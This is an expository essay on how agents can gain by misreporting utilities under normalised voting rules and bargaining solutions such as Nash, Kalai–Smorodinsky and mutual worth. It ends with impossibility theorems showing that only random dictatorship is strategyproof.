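Variance normalisation here fixes the sum of the squares of an agent's weights, so it works like a budget in quadratic voting, where x votes cost x². *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) credits this pricing rule with resisting strategic manipulation. With a fixed budget, however, putting more weight on one issue leaves less for the others. If an issue is worth w to an agent and q is the chance that a little more weight would swing it, the Cauchy–Schwarz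 argument gives a best weight proportional to qw. This is honest only when q is the same for every issue. Agent 1 knew that the first issue was safe and the second was close, so it moved weight from the first to the second.

### When beliefs differ

The same thing happens in elections when a voter's beliefs differ from the probabilities that the rule uses. Let P(x) be the voter's own estimate of each candidate's chance of winning, and p(x) the probability used to compute variance. The best report then satisfies

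v(x) − v̄ proportional to (P(x)/p(x)) × (u(x) − ū),

with v̄ the average under p and ū the average under P. If the two sets of probabilities agree, the ratio is 1 and the report is honest. Otherwise the voter exaggerates about the candidates it thinks likelier to win than the rule assumes, and moves the rest towards the average.

Suppose a voter values Z at 1, X at 0.6 and Y at 0. The rule treats all three as equally likely, but the voter gives X and Y a 49.5 per cent chance each and Z only 1 per cent. On a scale of 0 to 1, the voter's best report is 1 for X, 0 for Y and about 0.54 for its favourite, Z. This report gives its vote about two-thirds more weight between X and Y than an honest report would.

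Suppose 55 voters have these values and another 45 have the same values with X and Y exchanged. All 100 like Z best but think it has almost no chance. If they all report strategically, X wins with 55 points, while Z gets about 53.5 and Y gets 45. Under range voting with the same beliefs, each voter would give full marks to every candidate they value above about 0.31, and Z would win with 100 points.

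The more outcomes there are, the more an agent gains from this kind of flattening, which moves scores to the middle of the scale instead of the ends. Suppose an agent's utilities are spread evenly over 100 equally likely outcomes. If it reports them honestly, its best and worst outcomes are 3.4 standard deviations apart. If it scores the other 98 halfway between those two, they are 14.1 standard deviations apart. An agent that knows the choice is between its best and worst outcomes can therefore give its preference about four times as much weight.

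The voting theorist Jameson Quinn has warned strongly against variance normalisation. Quinn objects that voters in real elections do not share beliefs about who will win, and that quadratic voting encourages particularly bad strategic voting compared with other normalisations. The example of Z suggests why. The group can at least learn from a strategic range vote which candidates the voter finds acceptable, but it may learn almost nothing from a strategic variance vote about candidates outside the expected contest. Quinn also argues that a voting method should ultimately be judged by how good its outcomes are for the voters, rather than by whether it is strategyproof. By that test, range normalisation may do better in practice, because strategic voters turn it into approval voting, which is a fairly good system.

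Nobody has settled whether some variant of variance normalisation could allow for differing beliefs and still make honest reporting each agent's best strategy. The proof above would hold if each agent's variance were computed from its own probabilities, but the agent would have to report those probabilities and could lie about them. It would lower its measured variance, and so gain weight in the aggregate, by claiming that the outcomes it cares about most are improbable.

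Updating the shared probabilities as news comes in would help while everyone agrees, but it would also change the comparison between two parties whenever somebody learned something. To avoid this, *Statistical normalization methods* favors fixing the probabilities once, from the decision-maker's prior beliefs. However, once agents learn something that the fixed probabilities do not reflect, reporting honestly may no longer be their best option.

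### How the alternatives compare

Utilities can also be scaled by methods other than range and variance. Mean-max normalisation gives every agent the same utility gap between its best outcome and its average one. Mean-difference normalisation gives every agent the same average utility gap between two outcomes drawn at random. Armstrong compares all four methods, treating the policies that the group could follow as the options. He notes that any of them can sometimes reward a lie, so he judges them by other tests.

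One test is whether the scale stays the same if somebody lists an option twice. Suppose agent 1 values A, C and B at 1, 0.4 and 0, while agent 2 values them at 0, 0.3 and 1. If the three options are equally likely, A narrowly beats B under variance normalisation, because agent 1's utilities have a standard deviation of 0.411 and agent 2's have a larger one, 0.419. If A appears twice and each entry counts equally, the standard deviations become 0.424 and 0.408, and B wins. Whoever draws up the list can therefore change the result without anyone misreporting a utility. Under range normalisation, A and B tie whether A appears once or twice.

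Another test is whether a distinction that nobody cares about changes the scaling. Suppose a group will choose between two plans, worth 1 and 0 to some agent. The variance of its utility over the two policies is 0.25. Now suppose the proposal is equally likely to arrive in blue or black ink, and the group could choose differently in each case. There are now four policies, worth 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the variance falls to 0.125. Variance normalisation therefore scales the agent's utilities up by 41 per cent. Agents that care about other things get no such increase, so the agent gains influence over them. Armstrong considers this a big worry, since one can no longer ignore irrelevant facts when setting the scale. Range and mean-max normalisation don't have this problem, because neither the extremes nor the average change.

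The remaining test is whether a utility function and its opposite get the same scale, and mean-max fails it. The utilities 1, 1, 1, 0 have a gap of 0.25 between the best and the average, while 0, 0, 0, 1 have a gap of 0.75. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome therefore has three times the weight of an agent that wants only that outcome.

The table shows Armstrong's verdicts alongside the best report for agent 1 when it has linear influence and knows nothing about the other agents. Agent 1's true utilities are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

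| Scaling | Ignores duplicates? | Ignores irrelevant distinctions? | Treats opposites alike? | Agent 1's best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Mean-max | No | Yes | No | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Variance | No | No | Yes | 1, 0.8, 0.2, 0 |
| Mean difference | No | No | Yes | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

Range normalisation passes all of Armstrong's tests, although he calls it the "dumbest" of the methods. Variance normalisation fails two of them but is the only method under which the uninformed agent should be honest. Under mean-max normalisation, an agent gains weight by bringing its average utility close to its maximum, so it does best to report maximum utility for every outcome except its worst. For agent 1, this lie yields 47 per cent more than honesty. Under mean-difference normalisation, flattening its reported utilities gains it only about 6 per cent.

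Armstrong likes mean-max best. He reasons that the job of an agent with a single utility function is to move the world from a random policy to the best one, and mean-max measures that distance. He finds it harder to see why the worst possible outcome should affect the scale, as it does under range normalisation, and he suspects this encourages extortion.

### Scaling against a random dictator

The trouble with mean-max is the random policy. If one option leads to twenty further choices, it is unclear whether to count it once or twenty times. A random policy also includes options that no party would ever consider. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong replaces it with random dictatorship. If Uᵢ is an agent's utility function, its weight becomes

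1 / (Uᵢ under its own best policy − Uᵢ under the random dictator).

The rule multiplies each utility function by its weight, adds up the weighted functions and chooses the policy with the highest total. The random dictator only sets the scale, so a compromise can still win. Suppose each agent has a different favourite worth 1, they all share a second choice worth 0.5, and they value everything else at 0. A random dictator choosing the policy directly would never pick the second choice. Under Armstrong's rule, all the agents get the same weight, and the second choice wins if there are more than two of them.

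An agent can still gain weight by entering its utility function twice, though listing an option twice no longer matters. Suppose two agents want opposite things. Each has an expected utility of 0.5 under the random dictator, so they have equal weight. If agent 1 enters a second time under another name, each of its entries has an expected utility of 2/3 and a weight of 3, while agent 2 has an expected utility of 1/3 and a weight of 1.5. Agent 1's total weight is then 6, four times agent 2's. Armstrong noticed the same effect among honest parties and called it double counting. If nine agents agree and a tenth wants the opposite, the nine outweigh the tenth by 81 to 1. He considered some repairs, but they made the scale jump in certain cases.

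Readers of the proposal found other ways to manipulate it. If agents can choose which action to submit for the lottery, one of them might give up a little of its own utility to distort how the others' utilities are scaled. In the following example, agent 1's favourite is A and agent 2's is B. Agent 1 likes S almost as much as A, but S is worthless to agent 2.

| | A | M | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
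| Agent 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Agent 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total if agent 1 submits A | 4 | 4.6 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Total if agent 1 submits S | 2.82 | 2.71 | 2 | 1.64 |

If agent 1 submits A, agent 2 expects 0.75 from the lottery. Agent 2's gap is then 0.25, its weight is 4, and the compromise M wins. If agent 1 submits S, agent 2 expects only 0.5 and its weight falls to 2. Agent 1's weight also falls, from 2 to 1.82, but A now wins. The group never carries out S, so agent 1 risks nothing by submitting it. Deriving each agent's submission from its reported utilities would not prevent this, because agent 1 could report 1 for S and 0.99 for A, and A would still win.

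Two agents could also raise their weights by agreeing to submit the same action. Suppose three agents each value their own favourite at 1 and the other two favourites at 0, so that each expects 1/3 from the lottery. Two of them share a second choice worth 0.8 to both and nothing to the third. If both submit it, each expects 0.53, and their weights rise by 43 per cent while the third agent's stays the same. Armstrong accepted that his scaling, unlike random dictatorship, can be manipulated by lying, because each agent's choice changes everyone's weight.

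## How much can a bargainer gain by misstating its utility function?

The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' utility gains, does not change if a party multiplies all its reported utilities by a positive constant. But a party can gain by misreporting the shape of its utility function, most simply by hiding a dislike of risk.

### Hiding a dislike of risk

X and Y are dividing one unit of a good, and neither gets anything unless they agree. X's utility equals its share, so X is risk-neutral and indifferent between half the good and a coin toss for all of it. Y's utility is the square root of its share, so Y values the half at about 0.71 and the coin toss at only 0.5. Y is risk-averse because it prefers the certain half. Its utility function is concave, so each extra bit of the good adds less utility than the bit before.

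Write y for Y's share. If Y's utility is y^a and X's is (1 − y)^b, the Nash product is y^a(1 − y)^b. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives a/y = b/(1 − y), so

Y's share = a / (a + b).

With a = 1/2 and b = 1, Y gets a third of the good. If Y claims that a = 1, it gets half. The lie raises Y's true utility from 0.58 to 0.71 and reduces X's share from two thirds to half.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, applies the same mathematics to a country that is negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on the tariff t that the country will charge on European goods. The country wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. The Nash solution gives these tariffs:

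| | Union claims 1 − t | Union claims √(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| Country claims t | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Country claims √t | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Each side does better by claiming a straight line, whatever the other side claims.

In 1981 Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in general that a bargainer does better against a more risk-averse opponent. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, restate the theorem and give a test that helps explain it. At the Nash solution, a tiny transfer from X to Y must raise Y's gain by the same percentage as it lowers X's, because otherwise a transfer in one direction would increase the product of their gains. A party therefore gets more if its reported utility is more elastic at the settlement, that is, if a 1 per cent larger share raises it by a larger percentage. The elasticity of y^a is a. A straight line from 0 has an elasticity of 1 everywhere,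 and no concave function that starts at 0 can exceed that, because its slope at any point is no steeper than its average slope up to that point.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, proved that if the parties may claim only concave utility functions, each party's dominant strategy is to claim the least concave function that fits its known preferences. When there is only one good, that function is a straight line, so both parties claim a straight line and get half each.

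The more cautious party is the one that gains from lying, because a risk-neutral party already does best by telling the truth. If Y's true exponent were 0.1, Y would get only an eleventh of the good by being honest, but still half by lying. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, describes the result as biased in favour of the agent that had room to lie.

Y doesn't need to claim to be risk-neutral about everything. Rausser and Simon show that, under the Nash solution, only a party's attitude to risks involving poor outcomes affects its bargaining strength. Suppose Y claims that its utility rises in a straight line until it has half the good and then stays flat. Y appears extremely cautious about gambling for a large share, but it still gets half.

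Y also gains from the same lie under the main rival to Nash's solution, which Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the highest utility it could get from a deal that leaves the other party no worse off than if talks fail. If Y is honest, this happens where √y = 1 − y, which gives Y 0.38 of the good. If Y claims that its utility is linear, it again gets half.

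### Lying about several goods

With several goods, a party can also lie about which goods it prefers, and no claim is best against every opponent. Economists study this as a distortion game, in which each party chooses a utility function to report and a fixed rule then picks the outcome. Sobel (1981) proved in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* that distortion games such as the division of goods by range-normalised sums have equilibria in which the parties get what they would get in a market if they had equal incomes and acted on their true utilities.

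Suppose X and Y are dividing a kilo of apples and a kilo of bread. X prefers bread and has utility a^(1/3) b^(2/3), where a and b are the kilos of apples and bread it receives. Y prefers apples, is risk-averse, and has utility a^(1/3) b^(1/6). If both report honestly, the Nash solution gives Y half the apples and a fifth of the bread.

In Sobel's equilibrium, both parties claim to care only about the total weight of their food. The Nash solution gives each party at least half of the highest reported utility it could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. X claims to value all two kilos of food at 2, so it must get at least one kilo, whatever Y reports. Y can therefore get at most one kilo, as if it owned half of each good and could swap apples for bread kilo for kilo. Of the one-kilo baskets, Y likes two-thirds apples and one-third bread best. X faces the same limit and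 likes the remaining kilo best. Under the false reports, every division that gives each party a kilo is equally good, so Sobel also lets the parties state how they want to break ties.

*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs 2002) extends this result to any number of agents who bring their own goods to the bargain. It covers every bargaining rule that always selects a Pareto-optimal outcome and leaves nobody worse off than without a deal. If every agent truly prefers any bundle containing some of every good to any bundle missing one, the equilibria in which all agents claim linear utility functions lead exactly to market allocations.

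Although both parties lie about how much they value apples and bread, they reach a division that they can't both improve on, and neither prefers the other's basket. However, they gain nothing by choosing one bargaining rule over another, because the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions have the same market equilibria. If the parties start with unequal holdings, the market outcome reflects that inequality.

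The parties may also fail to reach a market outcome. Gómez notes that Sobel found ordinary equilibria in which the claimed utility functions are not straight lines, and Kıbrıs warns that manipulation can leave everybody worse off than necessary. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, two parties, each with half a unit of wealth, bargain over how much to spend on something they will share. Under a rule that switches abruptly from favouring one party to favouring the other, they can reach an equilibrium in which they spend 0.7 units between them. Both would be better off if the party that contributed less paid for another 0.1.

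### Pretending to love risk

An arbitrator can reject a utility function that isn't concave, but two parties bargaining alone have nobody to enforce such a limit. Gómez sees no reason why a party willing to lie would limit itself to risk-averse utility functions.

Suppose X and Y are both risk-neutral and are dividing a single good, but Y claims a utility of y⁹. If they can agree only on definite shares, the formula a/(a + b) gives Y nine-tenths of the good. If they can also agree on lotteries, the lie gains Y nothing. Under the claimed utility function, half the good is worth 0.002 and a coin toss for all of it is worth 0.5. The coin toss therefore has the highest Nash product, and Y's expected share is still a half. As in the example with apples and bread, X is guaranteed at least 0.5 because it honestly reported that the whole good is worth 1 to it.

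Gómez studies a game in which the parties settle on definite shares where possible, but toss a coin for the whole good if their claimed utility functions don't produce a well-behaved bargaining problem. Any efficient division can be an equilibrium outcome if, by their true utility functions, both parties like it at least as much as the coin toss. If Y's true utility is √y and X is risk-neutral, Y can get anywhere from a quarter to a half of the good. Under the concavity limit, Y always got half, the most it can get in this game.

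The party that commits to its claim first can choose the division within this range. X could claim a risk-loving utility function that values three-quarters of the good at only 0.5. Because the Nash solution guarantees X a claimed utility of at least 0.5, Y must either accept the remaining quarter or make a claim that leads to the coin toss, each of which is worth 0.5 to Y.

### Overstating the value of no deal

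So far, both parties have known that any share is better than no deal. But in many negotiations, neither party knows how good the other's alternatives are.

Let X and Y be risk-neutral again, and suppose Y claims to have another offer, worth as much to it as a share d of the good. The Nash product is now (y − d)(1 − y), so

Y's share = (1 + d) / 2.

If Y has no other offer but claims to have one worth 0.8, it gets nine-tenths of the good. The utility function Y reports is linear, and therefore concave, so allowing only concave functions would not rule out this misstatement.

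A bargaining solution would be odd if it ignored a party's alternatives. Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and Risk Sensitivity*, counts it in a solution's favour that a party's payoff rises when its no-deal position improves and the other's stays the same. But this property also rewards a party for inventing an outside offer, and it gives both parties reason to change what will really happen if talks fail. For example, if X has an alternative worth 0.2, Y can gain 0.1 by destroying it.

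Suppose an inspector confirms that neither party will get anything if talks fail. Y can still lie about how much it values each deal. It can claim that a share of 0.9 or more is worth 1, any smaller share is worth −K, and failing to reach a deal is worth 0, so that its claimed utility drops sharply when its share falls just below 0.9.

If the parties can agree on lotteries, only two divisions matter. In one, Y gets exactly 0.9, and in the other, X gets everything. If Y gets its 0.9 with probability p, X's expected utility is 1 − 0.9p and Y's claimed utility is p − K(1 − p). The product of these is highest when

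p = (1 + 1.9K) / (1.8(1 + K)),

or when p = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Y's true expected share is 0.9p.

| K | Most X could get without making Y refuse | Y's expected share, Nash | Y's expected share, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

With K = 0, Y gains nothing by lying. It gets 0.9 of the good with probability 5/9 and nothing otherwise, which averages to half the good. If Y were truly risk-averse, with a utility of √y, the lie would hurt it, because the lottery would be worth 0.53 to it, while the third of the good it would get by being honest would be worth 0.58.

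As K rises, Y claims to suffer more from getting less than 0.9, so it appears willing to accept only lotteries in which that outcome is unlikely. This reduces the most that X could get from any acceptable deal. X is still guaranteed half of that maximum, but when the maximum is 0.2, X is guaranteed only 0.1. To secure a larger share c with certainty, Y needs K = (2c − 1)/(1 − c), which is 98 for a share of 0.99.

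A higher K also makes Y look more risk-averse, although Y gained earlier by looking less so. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that greater risk aversion can help a bargainer when an agreement is a lottery that might leave them worse off than no deal, because they need better terms to make up for the risk.

### Armstrong's argument

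The cliff is an example of a general lie that Stuart Armstrong described in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013). He argues that under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a party that knows everyone's preferences can lie to get any outcome that both parties prefer to no deal, as long as that outcome isn't a lottery.

In the proof, the liar chooses an outcome O and lowers its claimed utility for every other admissible outcome until it appears to prefer no deal to any of them, which leaves only O for the solution to pick. The Nash solution may still choose a lottery that mixes O with another outcome, so the liar may have to lower its other claimed utilities a long way. In the cliff example, Y had to lower them to −8.

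Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the liar must also make O look fair. In the table, Y's share approaches 0.9 as K rises but never reaches it. Armstrong uses a version that compares each party's gain with what it would gain from its favourite outcome, even one the other party would refuse. Y can then claim that the whole good is worth 1, that 0.9 of it is worth only 0.1, and that anything less is worth −8. If Y gets 0.9 and X gets 0.1, each appears to gain a tenth of what its favourite outcome would give it. Armstrong finds this solution especially disappointing because it sacrifices some total benefit for fairness and still lets the liar choose the outcome. An honest party may get almost nothing while thinking it "got a good deal".

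In *Lying in negotiations* (2014), Armstrong generalised the argument and concluded that every bargaining solution is maximally vulnerable to lying. He now calls an outcome admissible if the honest party would reach it with some possible partner. A liar that knows the honest party's utility function can pretend to be that partner, so it can get any admissible outcome it wants.

This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't tell us how much the liar gains. Armstrong points out that it holds even for random dictatorship, where the liar's best choice among the admissible outcomes is the one it would have got by being honest.

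How much an informed liar can get therefore depends on which false claims the others will believe. The table below gives the limits on Y's share when the Nash solution is used to divide one good. The first three rows apply when everyone knows that any share is better than no deal.

| What Y can claim | Against an honest X that is risk-neutral | Against an honest X with a square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
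| Any concave function | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Any increasing function, with lotteries possible | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Any increasing function, with no lotteries | Almost everything | Almost everything |
| That some shares are worse than no deal | Almost everything | Almost everything |

"Maximally" is accurate for the last two rows. But if X and Y are dividing money, X has little reason to believe that Y would rather have nothing than 89 per cent of it. Y could more plausibly claim to have another buyer, or to need a certain minimum to make the deal worthwhile.

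### Why an outside disagreement point does not help

In an earlier post, Armstrong used two bargains to prove that lying sometimes benefits a party under any rule that treats the parties alike and never picks an outcome that both could improve on. The Nash solution is one such rule, although it might seem to leave a liar less to manipulate because its disagreement point doesn't depend on the reports. In this table, X's utility comes first.

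| Option | True utilities, first bargain | True utilities, second bargain | Reported utilities after a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95, 0.4 |
| C | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| D | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| E | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

Both true bargains are symmetrical, so honest reports lead to B in the first and E in the second. The reports match the last column if Y understates the value of B in the first bargain, or if X overstates the values of B and D in the second. Given these reports, the rule must choose B, a lottery between A and B, or a lottery between B and C, because both parties could improve on anything else.

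If the rule gives A any chance of winning, Y gains by lying in the first bargain, since Y gets a mixture of 1 and 0.95 instead of 0.95. If A has no chance, X gains by lying in the second bargain, since X gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55. The proof still works if an outside authority sets the value of no deal at 0 for both parties in every column, because neither lie changes that value.

The cliff example worked for the same reason. An authority can decide what happens if talks fail, and perhaps assign that outcome a utility of 0, but Y can still claim a lower utility for every other outcome.

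### Sharing gains by mutual worth

Armstrong's own proposal lets a liar gain even more. In *Gains from trade*, he suggests that two parties should each assign a utility of 0 to their starting position and 1 to the outcome they would choose if they controlled the other party's decisions. They then maximise the sum of their utilities. He calls this the mutual worth bargaining solution, because each party's scale depends on how much it would gain by controlling the other.

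In one example, a galactic republic meets a slug that owns at most a single leaf. The republic can gain only the leaf, so the solution rescales this tiny gain to one full point, which gives the republic's preferences enormous weight. The slug could gain a galaxy, so its preferences get very little weight.

The mutual worth solution can leave a party worse off than if it had not traded. Armstrong accepts this because a party that doesn't know whom it will meet can expect to win such deals as often as it loses them. On these scales, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same gain, h. The mutual worth solution gives them gains that add up to at least 2h, so it does at least as well on average.

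Wei Dai, replying to the post, showed how much the result depends on a party's stated ambitions. Suppose X and Y each own one unit of a good, and X is risk-neutral. Y values its first unit at 1, further amounts at a ninth of that rate up to a total of 1.9 units, and anything beyond that at nothing. Controlling X would be worth only 0.1 to Y, so the solution multiplies Y's utilities by ten. Further amounts of the good then count for 1.11 per unit in Y's hands and 1 per unit in X's, so Y ends up with 1.9 units and X with 0.1.

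In Wei Dai's example, Y reported its utility function honestly, but a risk-neutral Y could report the same function and nearly double its holdings. Here a party gains by pretending that more of the good would be worth little to it, whereas the opposite pretense helps under the Nash solution with one good. Armstrong agreed with the calculation and noted that a sudden jump in utility can help too. If X assigned a utility of 2 to any amount from 1.05 units up, it would get 1.05 units and Y only 0.95.

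Another of Wei Dai's examples shows how a bargainer can gain by changing the disagreement point. Alice owns 51 units of a good and Carol owns 49, and each values every unit equally. Alice could gain 49 units by controlling Carol, and Carol could gain 51 by controlling Alice. Each unit therefore counts for slightly more in Alice's hands, and the solution gives her all 100. Another reader then imagined that somebody offers Alice one more unit and Carol five more before the trade. If Alice accepts, she will have 52 units to Carol's 54, and Carol will get everything, so Alice turns down a gift that would have benefited them both.

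Armstrong replied that any method that maximises a sum will usually select an endpoint when the possible outcomes lie on a straight line. He expected this to matter less in practice, where people value each extra unit less than the last. One could also limit the solution to deals that benefit both parties, but he thought this would lower its average payoff.

### When both parties lie

Suppose X and Y can each either report honestly or use the cliff lie, with K = 8, to demand nine-tenths of the good. Their expected shares under the Nash solution are as follows, with Y's listed first.

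| | X honest | X demands 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Y honest | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Y demands 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

If both parties lie, every deal appears to leave at least one of them worse off than no deal, so they get nothing. With these numbers, lying is a game of chicken, although one of Armstrong's readers called it a prisoner's dilemma. Y should lie if X will be honest, but if X is certain to lie, Y does better by being honest and accepting a tenth. Each party therefore wants to commit to its lie first and make sure the other knows.

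If the second party sees the first party's report, it can counter with a misstatement of its own. Suppose Y has demanded 0.9 with K = 8. X can claim that a tenth of the good is slightly worse than nothing. The only deals that both parties then appear to accept are lotteries that give X a tenth of the good about eight times out of nine and all of it otherwise. These raise X's expected share from 0.1 to almost 0.2. Y can reduce this gain by initially claiming a larger K.

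Some readers thought that a party should refuse certain deals, even if they are better than nothing. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* develops this idea, calling an agent exploitable if it accepts less than a fair outcome would give it while its opponent gets more. An agent that follows this advice will turn down a tenth of the good if it considers half fair. But to judge what is fair, it needs to know what the deal is really worth to its opponent. One reader doubted that it could always tell an opponent that had altered its utility function from one that had always had the same values.

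The liar also needs information about the other bargainer. Suppose X may have another offer, worth 0.2 of the good to it, but Y doesn't know whether it does. If Y is honest, it gets 0.5 when X has no other offer and 0.4 when X has one. If Y demands 0.9 with K = 10, it gets 0.9 in the first case but nothing in the second, because no deal appears acceptable to both. Lying therefore raises Y's expected share only if the probability that X has no other offer is above 50%.

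Armstrong did not work out how well the solutions would hold up if both parties were ignorant, or whether a small lie could bring more than a small gain. A reader questioned whether the informed liar was realistic, arguing that parties who already know each other's preferences don't need to rely on claims about them, while parties who have only unverifiable claims have no reason to believe them. Armstrong answered that he was most worried about bargains in which one party knows far more about the other's preferences than the other knows about its own.

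## Can any rule for combining utilities be immune to false reports?

Random dictatorship never rewards lying, but every method covered so far that lets a compromise win rewards it in some situations. Theorems that three scholars proved between 1973 and 1980 explain why nobody has found an exception.

### Rules that leave nothing to chance

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the best known of these theorems, in 1973 and 1975. It concerns rules that pick a winner from every agent's ranking of the outcomes without using chance. If agents may hold any ranking and at least three outcomes can win, then either some agent can sometimes gain by reporting a false ranking, or the rule is a dictatorship, which always picks one particular agent's favourite.

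A proof by Barberà and Peleg is easy to follow when there are two agents. Suppose a rule is strategyproof, and hold agent 1's report fixed. Agent 2's menu is the set of outcomes it can produce by changing its report. If agent 2 reports truthfully, it must get its favourite outcome on the menu, because otherwise it would gain by submitting a report that produces that outcome.

The menu always contains agent 1's favourite, say A. Some pair of reports makes A win. If agent 2 submits its report from that pair, agent 1 can get A by submitting the other, so it must also get A by reporting honestly, or it would gain by lying.

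Agent 1's ranking affects agent 2's menu only through its top choice. Suppose two rankings with A at the top gave agent 2 different menus, only one of which contained B. If agent 2 liked B best and A second, B would win under one ranking and A under the other. If agent 1's true ranking were the one that made B win, agent 1 would gain by submitting the other.

Suppose that A is agent 1's favourite and that the menu contains a compromise, M, but not B. If agent 2 likes B best and M second, M wins. But the menu would be the same if agent 1 liked B better than M. Agent 1 could then claim B as its favourite, which would put B on the menu, and agent 2 would choose it. So the menu can't include only some of the other outcomes. It contains either A alone, in which case agent 1 decides, or everything, in which case agent 2 does. It can't switch between the two as agent 1's favourite changes, because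 agent 1 would then sometimes gain by claiming a favourite that left agent 2 no choice, so one of the agents is a dictator.

The theorem also covers rules that take utilities. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) explain in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* that a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance can't respond to strength of preference. If an agent could change the winner by changing its scores but not their order, it would submit whichever scores led to the outcome it ranked higher, even if those scores were false. Such a rule therefore uses only rankings, and the theorem applies. Adding utilities after range or variance normalisation picks a single winner except in a tie, and has no dictator, so under either normalisation an agent can sometimes gain by lying.

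### Rules that use lotteries

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules that turn everyone's rankings into a probability for each outcome. He proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a probability mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one agent's ranking or can choose between only two fixed outcomes.

One of his examples is random dictatorship. Another draws two outcomes at random and holds a majority vote between them. One of the two agents values A, M, B and D at 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the other values them at 0.2, 0.8, 1 and 0. Random dictatorship chooses A or B with equal probability, which is worth 0.6 to each agent. The vote, with ties broken by a coin toss, chooses A, M or B with equal probability, which is worth 0.67 to each. But the vote can fail to choose the outcome that everyone likes best. If both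 agents liked M best, M would still win only half the time, because it wouldn't always be drawn.

Gibbard showed that if there are at least three outcomes and the rule never picks an outcome when there is another that everybody prefers, only random dictatorships are immune to false reports. The agents need not have equal chances of being the dictator, but their chances can't depend on the ballots. He called any such mixture "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions".

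### Rules that take utilities and use lotteries

Utilities might seem to offer more room. A rule could give the compromise a chance only when both agents score it highly. In 1980 Aanund Hylland proved, in a paper he never published, that this doesn't work either. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007) set out the theorem in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*. There are at least three outcomes. Each agent has a single favourite but may value the other outcomes in any way. The rule takes everyone's range-normalised utility function and returns a lottery. It must respect unanimity, so an outcome that is everyone's favourite wins for certain. A rule that meets these conditions is strategyproof if and only if it is a random dictatorship:

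chance of x = sum of βᵢ over all agents i whose favourite is x,

where each βᵢ is a fixed number and they add up to 1. No score below the top one has any effect.

When agents may have several favourites, the result is slightly weaker. Nandeibam (2013) proves in *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences* that a strategyproof rule that respects unanimity must still give each agent a fixed chance of being the dictator. The winner must then be one of the dictator's favourites, but the rule may choose among them in various ways, some of which reward lies. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015), no version of random dictatorship that allows ties is both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker standard of strategyproofness. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected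 Utility* (2026) also derives random dictatorship for rules that draw a set of outcomes instead of a single one.

### Why strength of preference cannot count

Suppose a rule chooses among three outcomes, A, B and M, for two agents, and treats the agents alike and the outcomes alike. Agent 1 likes A best and agent 2 likes B best. Each values M at almost 1 and the other's favourite at 0. The rule gives M a chance of 0.2, so by symmetry A and B each get 0.4. The rule also never picks an outcome that both agents like least.

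If agent 1's true preferences change slightly, so that M is its favourite and A comes just behind, agent 2 could make M certain by claiming M as its favourite too, which would be worth almost 1 to it. Reporting honestly must be worth at least as much to agent 2, so A, which it values at 0, can have almost no chance. That leaves M and B. When only two outcomes can win, an agent submits whatever report gives the one it prefers the greater chance, so the split can't depend on how strongly either agent feels. Equal treatment then gives M and B a half chance each.

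Agent 1 therefore gets about 0.5 by reporting honestly. But if it claims that A is its favourite and M comes just behind, the rule gives A a chance of 0.4 and M a chance of 0.2. Agent 1 values both at about 1, so it gets about 0.6 by lying. Giving M a smaller chance would only reduce the gain from lying. To remove the incentive, the rule must give M no chance when the agents disagree about A and B.

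Lower scores for M don't change this. Suppose an agent raises its value for M from u to u′ and nothing else changes, and let p and p′ be M's chances before and after. Honesty must be best in both cases, and adding the two conditions gives

(u′ − u)(p′ − p) ≥ 0.

So a higher score can never reduce M's chance. If M has no chance when both agents value it at almost 1, it has none when they value it less.

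Hylland's theorem doesn't need the assumption about shared top outcomes. Dutta, Peters and Sen also tried to do without it, but John Hegeman found a gap in their proof. In an erratum, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) list this assumption among three that might fill the gap. Separate proofs by Hylland and Nandeibam still support the theorem.

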